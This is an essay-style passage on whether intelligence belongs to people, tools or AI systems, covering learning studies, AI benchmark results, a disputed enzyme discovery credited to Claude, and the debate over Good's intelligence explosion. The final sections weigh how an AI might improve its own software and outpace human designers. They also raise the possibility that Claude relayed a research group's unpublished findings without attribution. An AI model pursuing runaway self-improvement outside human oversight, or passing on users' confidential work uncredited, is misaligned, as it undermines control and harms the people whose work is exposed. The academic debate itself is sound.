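Chess players also learn from computers. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the gradual spread of chess computers to study people who trained with them. The players improved, especially because human training partners were scarce, but they didn't learn to exploit the kinds of mistake that people make and computers don't. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* analysed 2.8 million decisions by top players and found that their play improved substantially after personal computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s, and again after neural-network programs appeared in the late 2010s. Bilalic, Graf and Vaci (2026), in *Computers and chess masters*, extended the analysis to over 11.6 million decisions. Other changes in those years may also have contributed, but the players almost certainly learned from the machines.

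This is the exception in the individualist's prediction, where a tool's benefit lasts because the person has learned from it. The opposite can also happen. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students one of three kinds of help with practice problems in mathematics. Some students had their usual books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was designed not to give away the answers.

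During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with only books and notes, and students with the tutoring version did 127% better. All of them then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised with only books and notes. The tutoring version largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better than students who had practised without AI.

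The embedded view explains this easily. The chatbot did some of the work that would have taught the students mathematics, so they learned less. Clark and Chalmers could compare taking the chatbot away with removing part of a student's brain. That would explain why the students lost their 48% advantage, but not why they then did worse than classmates who had never had a chatbot. For that, Clark and Chalmers also need to say that the students' unaided ability had developed less.

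Two experiments suggest that the way people use AI affects how much they learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after they had access to AI. Those who spent more of the middle stage reasoning on their own improved more by the end. An extra minute of reasoning alone was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers, but it may not have caused the gain, because people who were going to improve anyway may have chosen to work alone more. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people who had worked with two AI assistants, one acting as an expert and the other as a fellow learner, did best on mathematics afterwards without help.

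People can also learn a tool so thoroughly that they no longer need it. Children in parts of Asia learn to calculate on an abacus and then to imagine one. On a Japanese abacus, each column stands for one digit and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each, so a 7 is the five bead and two of the ones. With enough practice, a child can move the imagined beads and read off the answer.

David Barner and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested whether learning the mental abacus improves more than arithmetic. They followed 204 children in India, aged five to seven at the start, for three years, and randomly assigned them to learn the mental abacus or take extra conventional mathematics lessons. The abacus group became better at arithmetic but did not improve more than the other group in basic abilities such as working memory. Children who began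 with better spatial working memory benefited more from the abacus training.

This trial gives some support to individualists. The children got better at what the tool was for, but their more general abilities did not change. One of those abilities also affected how much each child benefited, as Rupert would expect.

But the trial also provides a real counterpart to Clark and Chalmers's imaginary Tetris implant. A child with a wooden abacus and a child who imagines one may go through the same steps to get the same answer, yet only the child with the imaginary abacus can use it in an exam that bans equipment. An individualist can answer that this child has learned something and can take it anywhere. The other child could take a small wooden abacus almost anywhere too, but could no longer calculate this way if someone took it away.

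## Whether AI systems are intelligent in themselves

Studies of people working with AI mostly treat the AI as a tool, like an abacus. Unlike an abacus, an AI system can now work for days without anyone's help. It might be intelligent in its own right, or it might only extend the intelligence of the people who use it and the people whose writing it learned from. If it is intelligent in its own right, the intelligence might belong to the model alone or to the model together with its harness.

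An AI system could also be intelligent and an extension of someone else's mind. Clark and Chalmers thought a waiter could store a customer's beliefs about food, and the waiter has a mind too. So evidence that AI extends human thinking isn't evidence that it lacks intelligence of its own.

### Models as libraries and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that the large models behind chatbots aren't best understood as intelligent agents. They compare models to writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out, and to markets, which summarise information. A buyer can respond to a price without knowing how the goods were made, because the price already reflects that information. Similarly, a model condenses an enormous amount of human writing, loses much of the detail, and can then rework what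 is left, for example by putting ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

Shalizi (2025), one of Farrell's co-authors, explains why they call large models a cultural technology. Ideas can pass between minds only in some outward form, such as speech or diagrams, and a cultural technology changes how this happens. He thinks large models do this, and calls them "a new form of information retrieval". *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) repeats this view and calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

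Models clearly depend on human culture, but so do people. A scholar may have learned nearly everything they know from books, yet people still credit the scholar with intelligence of their own. Anyone who argues from this dependence that models are not intelligent in themselves therefore also needs to identify something that people do and models don't.

Farrell and colleagues say intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Without people who do these things, culture would have nothing worth passing on. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do them too, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from human ability. They thought large models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity, and that making the models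 bigger would not turn them into agents.

### What chatbots are said to lack

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, are less dismissive. They start from humanity's greatest achievements, such as scientific theories, and conclude that, besides language, these require invention, complex inference, self-awareness and a body. They think many animals have all four to some degree, so human intelligence isn't different in kind from animal intelligence.

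Pothos and Widdows grant chatbots inference because they can follow complicated arguments, but are more doubtful about invention because the new claims chatbots came up with usually seemed wrong. Chatbots also have no body, and therefore no needs and no curiosity. As far as anyone knows, they aren't self-aware either, which would limit their ability to reflect on what they don't yet understand.

Some of the evidence for this list soon became outdated. Pothos and Widdows asked ChatGPT to draw a chessboard at the start of a game. It produced a stylish but inaccurate picture, which they took as a sign that it couldn't see what it was doing. They tried again about five weeks later, after an upgrade, and the picture was more accurate.

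The requirement of a body has a deeper problem. Pothos and Widdows say that a good concept of intelligence should be able to include agents with no body, yet they make a body one of their four requirements. They also say it shouldn't matter how a system produces intelligent behaviour. If so, a body and self-awareness can matter only because great achievements are impossible without them, which is a prediction that could turn out to be false.

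### Working on open problems without people

Mathematics is a good field for testing this prediction because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. Each had to be hard enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

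Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AIs on math problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each AI had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A separate program then checked that the AI had proved exactly the right statement. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two problems (3%).

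This is a low score on a very hard test, but even one success would be hard to explain as looking up the answer. Nobody knew a proof of any of the problems when Bloom chose them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the models tested by late October were trained on material from no later than June 2026, before any of the problems had been solved. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Many of these solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month, which Epoch AI doesn't count towards any model's score. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI says that AI had already made significant contributions of its own to research mathematics by July. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

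Farrell and colleagues could still call a new proof a recombination of human work. They say that large models might discover connections no person has noticed, and the AIs in this test could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. But human mathematicians also build on earlier papers, so if finding a new proof counts as information retrieval, much of human mathematics does too. Unlike a library, the AIs also proved new theorems when left running for 72 hours.

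The results also count against Pothos and Widdows's doubts about invention. A proof that settles an open problem is new and, unlike a chatbot's made-up facts, correct. The results do less to weaken their point about curiosity, because Bloom chose the problems and the AI didn't need curiosity to solve them.

Epoch AI gave the AIs in this test a command line, algebra software, a lasting memory and the ability to pass parts of the job to other agents. This is decomposed cognition with no person doing any of the steps. The objection that models have no conception of truth is also much weaker if a proof checker such as Lean is part of what is intelligent. A model may be a poor judge of its own proof, but Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the model can then try something else. Together, the model and the checker can tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

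### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Outside mathematics, it is often harder to tell how much an AI did by itself. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a group of bacterial-virus genes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

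Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a mystery protein. Anthropic named this system ART. People gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow. Nobody knew what ART was for, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

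The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic's claim was about the wider system, including the repeats and the additional protein.

A few days later, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen questioned whether Claude had made the discovery by its own reasoning or partly through his team's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he said the announced finding matched their work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek*, a Turkish account of the dispute, names him as Mestre. He said his team had studied ART and related molecules for four years, had regularly used Anthropic's models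 for the last three, and had not yet published its findings.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published study that described ART. It also said that Claude had not been trained on what users typed, and that the company's biology team had no access to records of it.

Anthropic mentions only published work, so these statements don't contradict each other about who was first. Mestre's team may well have found ART years before Claude did. That would affect who deserves credit, but not necessarily how able Claude is. Alfred Russel Wallace was no less intelligent for arriving at natural selection after Charles Darwin, who hadn't yet published it. Hindustan Times also reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. So several groups could quite possibly find something like this at about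 the same time.

Whether any of the Copenhagen findings reached Claude matters more for judging its ability. If they did, Claude may have passed one group's unpublished result to another. The comparison with a library would then fit well, except that libraries usually name the author and Claude did not. If they didn't, one of the agents noticed a pattern that almost everyone else had missed. Anthropic is in the best position to know, but it has an interest in the answer. An outside investigator would need to examine Claude's training data and the records of the search.

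Thorndike distrusted stories about clever dogs partly because the storyteller rarely knew what the dog had already learned. The enzyme story has the same weakness. The mathematics test is more like his puzzle boxes, because the experimenters chose problems whose solutions nobody could have taught the AI beforehand.

Even if Claude learned nothing from Copenhagen, it doesn't deserve all the credit. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents their instructions, and biologists already knew from CRISPR that repeats beside a gene can be important. It is also unclear which part of the AI to credit. One agent noticed the repeats, but it might never have looked in the right place if the other agents hadn't sorted through the rest of the data. Still, the agents did more than de Prony's clerks, because they had to decide for themselves what was worth pursuing.

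Some AI systems now seem to be intelligent in their own right, at least if intelligence means succeeding at difficult and unfamiliar tasks. The mathematics results are better evidence for this than the enzyme. People who think, as Romanes did, that intelligence requires life or consciousness can still disagree, because neither result shows that an AI is alive or conscious.

### One model with two scores

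If an AI system is intelligent, we still have to decide how much of the system to include. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, shows how much this can matter. It is a set of small, turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore each game, work out its goal and reach it, preferably in few moves. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the organisation that runs the test, gives two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. It announced them on the same day, for the same model and the same set of games. The main difference was the harness:

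| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so comparing scores in the same row is fairer. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by about 36 percentage points and cut the cost by about a third, from $26,098 to $17,332.

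In the Standard harness, Astra writes notes as it plays and carries forward only those it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, from one request to the next. When the record gets long, it shortens the record through compaction so that the model can keep using it. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its maker intended.

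OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the 99.9% to the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits it to the harness, pointing out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol used the Standard harness.

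That comparison was unfair, but the headline goes too far the other way. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of letting Sol keep its reasoning and use compaction. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give only about 23%. This estimate is rough because the two tests may not have used the same games, but it suggests that similar software helps one model much more than another. Astra also did far better than Sol when both used the Standard harness. The high score therefore depended on both the model and the harness.

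### Where the model ends

Astra's score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, like its 99.9%, depended on software outside the model. A model only turns an input into an output, so some software has to show it the game and carry out its moves. Astra also relied on its notes, in which it invented a compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for moving parts of a game in the right order. In the Standard harness, Astra was rather like Otto, who can use what is in his notebook but can't remember the thoughts that led him to write it.

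The Provider Adapter's extra features are also unlike most tools. They let the model keep using its own earlier reasoning, and they don't include a calculator or any advice about the games. People naturally use their earlier reasoning when they play, so by that standard the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with them. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

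ARC Prize distinguishes a third harness, called PRO-LONG, from the other two. In it, Astra could also write and run computer programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go, then a fourth to check these predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says the results in this harness are the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run programs and had no scratch pad.

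This is a sensible rule for comparing Astra with people, but it doesn't show that the other scores belong to the model alone. The human players had no scratch pad, yet the Standard harness depends on written notes, which partly make up for a memory that people already have. The programs do more than make up for missing memory, but Astra made them itself, so it deserves more credit for them than George does for his factory.

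Rupert's test gives some support to crediting the model with intelligence, because the model is the part that carries over from one harness to another. But a model like Astra normally doesn't change while it plays, so it can learn from a game only if something keeps a record. Romanes and Wang both make learning from experience central to intelligence, so on their definitions a model with some kind of memory is a better candidate than the model alone. That memory might be software in the harness, but it would be odd to exclude it just because an engineer can switch it off.

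Success at these games also weakens the claim that AI systems are very far from being agents. Astra had to explore, build a picture of how each game worked and correct it when it was wrong. Farrell and colleagues thought these were some of the abilities that distinguished intelligent agents from large models. But the games are small and predictable. Each also has a built-in goal, and finding a hidden goal is easier than thinking of a new one. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

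### A general factor for AI models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied AI models the way Spearman studied schoolchildren. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, mainly because companies had not tested every model on every benchmark. For his main analysis, he used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Only 19 models had scores on all five.

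The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% that is typical for people. Models that did well on one benchmark nearly always did well on the others. This was partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, just as ten-year-olds would outscore five-year-olds on every test. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the component's share fell to 77%.

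He also compared seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with seven released between April and September 2024. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance in the earlier group and 77% in the later one. Krakauer thinks the figure fell because companies stopped building models in the same way and began to specialise, for example by training them to reason step by step or to write code.

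With only seven models in each period, one or two unusual models could have caused much of the fall. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and scores closer to the maximum have less room to vary, which can weaken the correlations between them. Specialisation is therefore a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The fall also does not mean that the newer models were less intelligent, since g describes how abilities vary together, not how high they are.

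### Is there a second factor?

If models had specialised, their scores might reflect two separate abilities, such as reasoning and recall. Krakauer checked this with a permutation test, shuffling the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times to destroy any real connection between benchmarks. A component counted as real only if it was larger than the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled tables.

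With five benchmarks, there are 5 units of variance to explain. In the later period, the first component accounted for 3.87 units, well above the 2.91 needed to pass the test. The second accounted for only 0.56, below the required 1.80. His other analyses gave similar results, so the tests confirm one general factor but not a second. The four models he had from after September 2024 seemed to show two factors, but four is too few for the test.

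After removing the general factor, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as another sign of specialisation and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the method would produce negative correlations anyway. If a student's marks are 70, 60 and 50, subtracting their average leaves 10, 0 and −10. These remainders must add up to zero, so if one is high, others must be low. Removing a general factor that affects all the benchmarks almost equally has nearly the same effect. With five benchmarks, the remaining correlations would average about −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another.

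After the general factor was removed, scores in competition mathematics correlated with those in advanced science, and scores in school arithmetic with those in programming. These pairings could reflect real strengths and weaknesses, but the average correlation of −0.24 is almost exactly what we would expect without any trade-off.

### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac had already found a general factor in a much larger sample. According to Krakauer, their 2024 study covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and the factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought the scores showed achievement rather than intelligence, and proposed the term "artificial general achievement".

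They based this on the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Crystallised intelligence depends on what someone has learned, such as their vocabulary. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems with little help from earlier knowledge. Ilić and Gignac thought the models' scores fitted the crystallised kind and found little evidence of the fluid kind. This is close to Chollet's objection that training can give a machine skill without making it good at learning.

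That interpretation was reasonable for tests made up largely of school and university subjects, but it doesn't automatically apply to newer systems or other tests. Knowing a lot of facts helps little in an ARC-AGI-3 game with unfamiliar rules, so Astra's results look more like evidence of fluid intelligence. However, success in one family of games doesn't show that it can handle every kind of new problem equally well.

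### What tools have to do with the general factor

Krakauer ends with a much broader claim, that intelligence is "a property of the expanded individual-tool system". This is close to Barack and Jaegle's view that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, but it doesn't follow from Krakauer's correlations. The benchmarks were designed for models without tools, and his data don't record which tools any model used, so the same scores could come from models whose intelligence was entirely their own.

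He also argues that people's growing abilities come from their tools and institutions, because writing, mathematics and science all appeared after the human brain had largely stopped evolving. He compares testing a model without its usual tools to testing a literate person without letting them write. The history is good evidence that tools explain much of the change in what people can do. It doesn't show that the tools are part of what is intelligent, because people also needed brains that could invent and use them. There can also be good reasons to test people without letting them write, as in Wechsler's arithmetic test.

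The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence for Krakauer's claim than his own data, because they compare the same model in different harnesses. They show that a model's score can be misleading unless we know which harness it used. There is no obvious reason for his further claim that a general factor stops being well defined once models use tools. Researchers could give every model the same search engine, calculator and memory, retest them, and calculate the general factor in the usual way.

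## What the intelligence explosion argument assumes about who is intelligent

If AI systems can be intelligent in their own right, they might one day be better than people at designing AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good thought this would set off a runaway process. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has roughly these steps:

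1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every individual person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Philosophers such as David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have since defended similar arguments. According to the philosopher Thorstad, a non-trivial minority of AI researchers also accept the idea.

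The second premise treats machine design as the work of a single intellect. If one person designs each machine, a machine that is better at design than every individual person will also be better than its own designer. But large teams design modern computers, using many tools. Suppose 1,000 engineers build a machine that is a far better designer than any one of them. The engineers together, with their tools, might still be better than the machine, and the machine might then be unable to design anything as good as itself.

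The argument is fairly easy to repair. The engineers could run 1,000 copies of the machine, or Good could have required the machine to surpass a whole laboratory with its equipment. The explosion would then be harder to start, but the later steps would be the same.

Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. He gave that machine tools of its own, including a large electronic computer and a multimillion-dollar system for retrieving information. But he compared it with a "man" without mentioning what equipment the man had. If the man had none, Good was comparing what a machine can do with tools to what a person can do without them.

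The *intelligence explosion* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, also describes a single machine. It defines an explosion as what happens if a machine intelligence gets fast, consistent returns over a long period from work on its own cognitive powers.

It is also unclear which person the machine has to beat. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that human intelligence is a range and asks whether a machine would have to exceed the smartest human ever. Even a machine that did so might not be intelligent enough to start a runaway process. Good thought the step from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence would be short. He also thought, without giving evidence for the figure, that doubling the cost of the machine would probably be enough.

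### Chollet's case against an explosion

Chollet attacked the idea of a single designer in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes most of its main claims and answers them one by one in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found.)

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on its situation. He doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to a human body. The brain also needs a human upbringing, since children who grow up in the wild may never learn to speak. Someone born with great potential 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have faced few intellectual challenges. Even today, people with exceptional IQs don't have proportionally exceptional power over the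 world. Chollet concludes that a better brain achieves little unless its surroundings improve too.

Chollet also thinks that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in books, computers, science and the rest of civilisation. No individual can build a superhuman AI, though civilisation may eventually do so. He infers that a superhuman AI won't be able to build a better one by itself either, which directly challenges Good's second premise.

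Finally, Chollet argues that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time without exploding. People use tools to make better tools, but he thinks progress has been roughly linear. He thinks physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. When one part of the system improves, others hold it back. As knowledge grows, for instance, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly. Chollet expects AI to become part of this process without fundamentally changing it.

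### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky doesn't think it matters whether intelligence belongs to an individual. If a set of computers pursues its goals coherently, he expects the same practical consequences whether we call it one agent or a hundred. So he could accept that intelligence belongs to systems, and add that such a system might consist entirely of machines.

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and thinks it shows nothing useful about the limits of AI.

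Yudkowsky explains why with a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) on the next toss. After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than always giving heads a probability of 73%. But if heads and tails alternate for eight tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/10, whereas most people would notice the pattern. People are therefore more general predictors than the rule, which is an advantage only because the world has patterns.

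He makes the same point about the octopus. People can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither evolved there. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be general, but Chollet could point out that people needed spacesuits and an enormous organisation to reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky's main answer to the point about high-IQ people is that all human brains are very similar, so the achievements of the cleverest people don't show what a very different kind of mind could do. In the same way, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that no human could. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, but that didn't prevent humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees.

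This defeats Chollet's inference from the range of human ability, but it is weaker evidence that a better mind would quickly transform the world. Human brains existed long before anyone built a rocket, so a better brain may make a much more capable civilisation possible without producing one quickly. Yudkowsky could answer that AI would need less time because it can copy knowledge directly, while every new person has to learn from nothing.

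The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an example of a single system overtaking what a civilisation has accumulated. Human Go players learn from other players and a huge stock of past games. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and after three days it was far better than any human. But a computer can play a game of Go quickly and determine for certain who won. Someone who designs a new chip has to make it and test it, and copying AlphaGo Zero's method wouldn't make the factory any faster.

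Yudkowsky also mentions an online game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who were guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that people don't combine very efficiently, partly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. It is only one game, but it shows that a large group can be worse at something than one very able person. However, the group had to agree on each move, whereas researchers can work on different problems at once.

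### How much brains hold research back

Chollet claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine researchers who think 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster.

If the researchers did the same work in the same order, thinking 1,000 times faster would make them fifty times faster overall only if less than 2% of their time now goes on anything other than thinking. If waiting for experiments took 20% of their time, they would be only about five times faster. Yudkowsky does allow that they could choose smaller experiments, which would reduce the waiting. His fiftyfold figure is a guess, but even a fivefold gain would be a very large change, so Chollet's claim seems too strong.

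They also disagree about the historical record, though less than it first appears. Yudkowsky objects that world economic output has grown exponentially, but broadly agrees that science has recently advanced at a steady pace. He blames human bureaucracies for that pace, and doesn't expect them to hold back a single unified agent in the same way.

Chollet gives investment as an example of a process that improves itself without exploding, since people with more money can make more money. But money that earns a constant rate of interest grows exponentially, which fits poorly with his claim that such processes tend to be linear. Yudkowsky adds that feedback can also be much faster than anything in the economy, as in a nuclear bomb, where neutrons release more neutrons. The harmless growth of bank accounts therefore doesn't show that other feedback processes are safe.

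### Tools that build better tools

In a blog post about Chollet's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of what it claims about people, including that the individuals who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. But he disagrees with its conclusion about progress. He thinks science has been accelerating, because people use its results to do more science. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

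Barak also thinks that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery, even if none of them were geniuses. He doesn't expect progress to happen that way, and would rather we stopped treating computers as a new species. But he shows that someone can agree that progress comes from a whole system of people and tools and still expect progress to speed up.

The writer Magnus Vinding is more sceptical. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that machines already help to design better machines, and that parts of this process are already superhuman, since no person could do the calculations that design software does. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then make their computers better at designing the next ones. Naam calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence,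 but its growth has slowed.

Engelbart wanted this kind of loop. Intel's history shows that it can exist without running away, but human engineers have always been part of it, and they didn't think any faster as the chips got faster. Good's argument is about what happens when machines take over the engineers' part as well, so Intel's history can't settle it.

Vinding anticipates this objection. He doubts that programmers are the main limit on progress, and thinks that even a million times as many would soon run short of chips and energy. To get more, they would have to improve much of the rest of the economy. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. This is probably right for an AI that needs new factories and power stations, but it is less clear for one that can improve its own software on existing computers, since it might become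 much more capable before it needed more of them.

### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Someone with a calculator has much more techne for multiplication than an equally intelligent person with an abacus. Techne is close to what equipped performance measures. Jebari and Lundborg say that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably.

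They also say that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that if machines overtake human techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive. They therefore think human organisations could control AI.

The inference makes sense if a machine has to pass through the human range. Suppose a machine's techne doubles every year. If the most capable person has four times as much techne as the least capable, the machine will take two years to get from the bottom of the range to the top. If the most capable person has 1,000 times as much, it will take about ten years, which would give people more time to respond.

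But the length of the transition also depends on how fast the machine improves. If its techne doubled every week, it would cross even the thousandfold range in about ten weeks. So wide variation among people makes a slow transition more likely only if we already have reason to expect the machine to improve fairly slowly.

Machines may also be able to skip most of the range. People differ in techne partly because some have better tools, and a new tool can make someone much more capable almost at once. An AI system that received a laboratory's software and records might improve just as suddenly. Since Good's explosion starts only when machines surpass the best human designers, a slow rise to that point wouldn't guarantee slow progress afterwards.

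The idea of techne does show that machines have to meet a rising standard. Each new AI system also becomes a tool for people, so the next one has to outperform people using the previous one. This may not slow machines down for long, because people using an AI sometimes do worse than the AI alone.

### Intelligence explosions in societies

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, accept that there will be an intelligence explosion but think Good's picture of it, a single giant mind that improves itself, is almost certainly wrong. They say human intelligence is already collective, and that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of joining minds together, not from better brains. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let them coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime.

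Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding what the accounts did for the wider economy. They conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The scribe was in much the same position as de Prony's clerks, and the example is weak for the same reason, since an official may have understood the accounts.

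Evans and colleagues also find a kind of society inside individual AI models. They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, work through hard problems by simulating a debate between speakers with different points of view, who question and check each other. Prompting the models to do more of this made them more accurate. Models also began to do this by themselves when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

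They expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city. They say it is in one sense "already here", citing *Plurality* (2024), a book by the economist Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang and others about technology that helps people collaborate. On this view, greater-than-human intelligence is social, people already live with some of it, and the main task is to design good institutions for it.

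This disagrees with Good less than it seems. Good meant a rapid process in which machines design machines, but the spread of writing took thousands of years, so calling both "explosions" doesn't show that the next one will be gradual. If debate inside a single model improves its reasoning, one machine can also have some of the advantages of a society. A company could run a million agents in one data centre, and from the outside they might behave much like Good's single designer.

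People still disagree about whether one system would gain most of the new ability or many would share it. Vinding calls this the main point of contention between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in their debate, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, and agrees with Hanson that growth is considerably more likely to be spread across many systems. The answer would greatly affect who has power, but growth could be fast either way.

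### What is supposed to explode

Exponential growth in intelligence requires a quantity that can be plotted against time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that intelligence doesn't provide one, at least if nobody can rank intelligences on a single line. The paper defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to decide how much each should count. One reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another equally reasonable one gives a very different score.

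They expect AI to remain "strange", meaning superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that people find easy. This makes it especially hard to rank AI systems against people.

Good can avoid part of the objection because his argument doesn't need a single score for intelligence. It needs machines that are good at designing machines, even if they are bad at other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that designing machines also takes many different abilities. It does, but the results are easier to compare than the abilities, because engineers can measure how long each new design takes and how well it performs.

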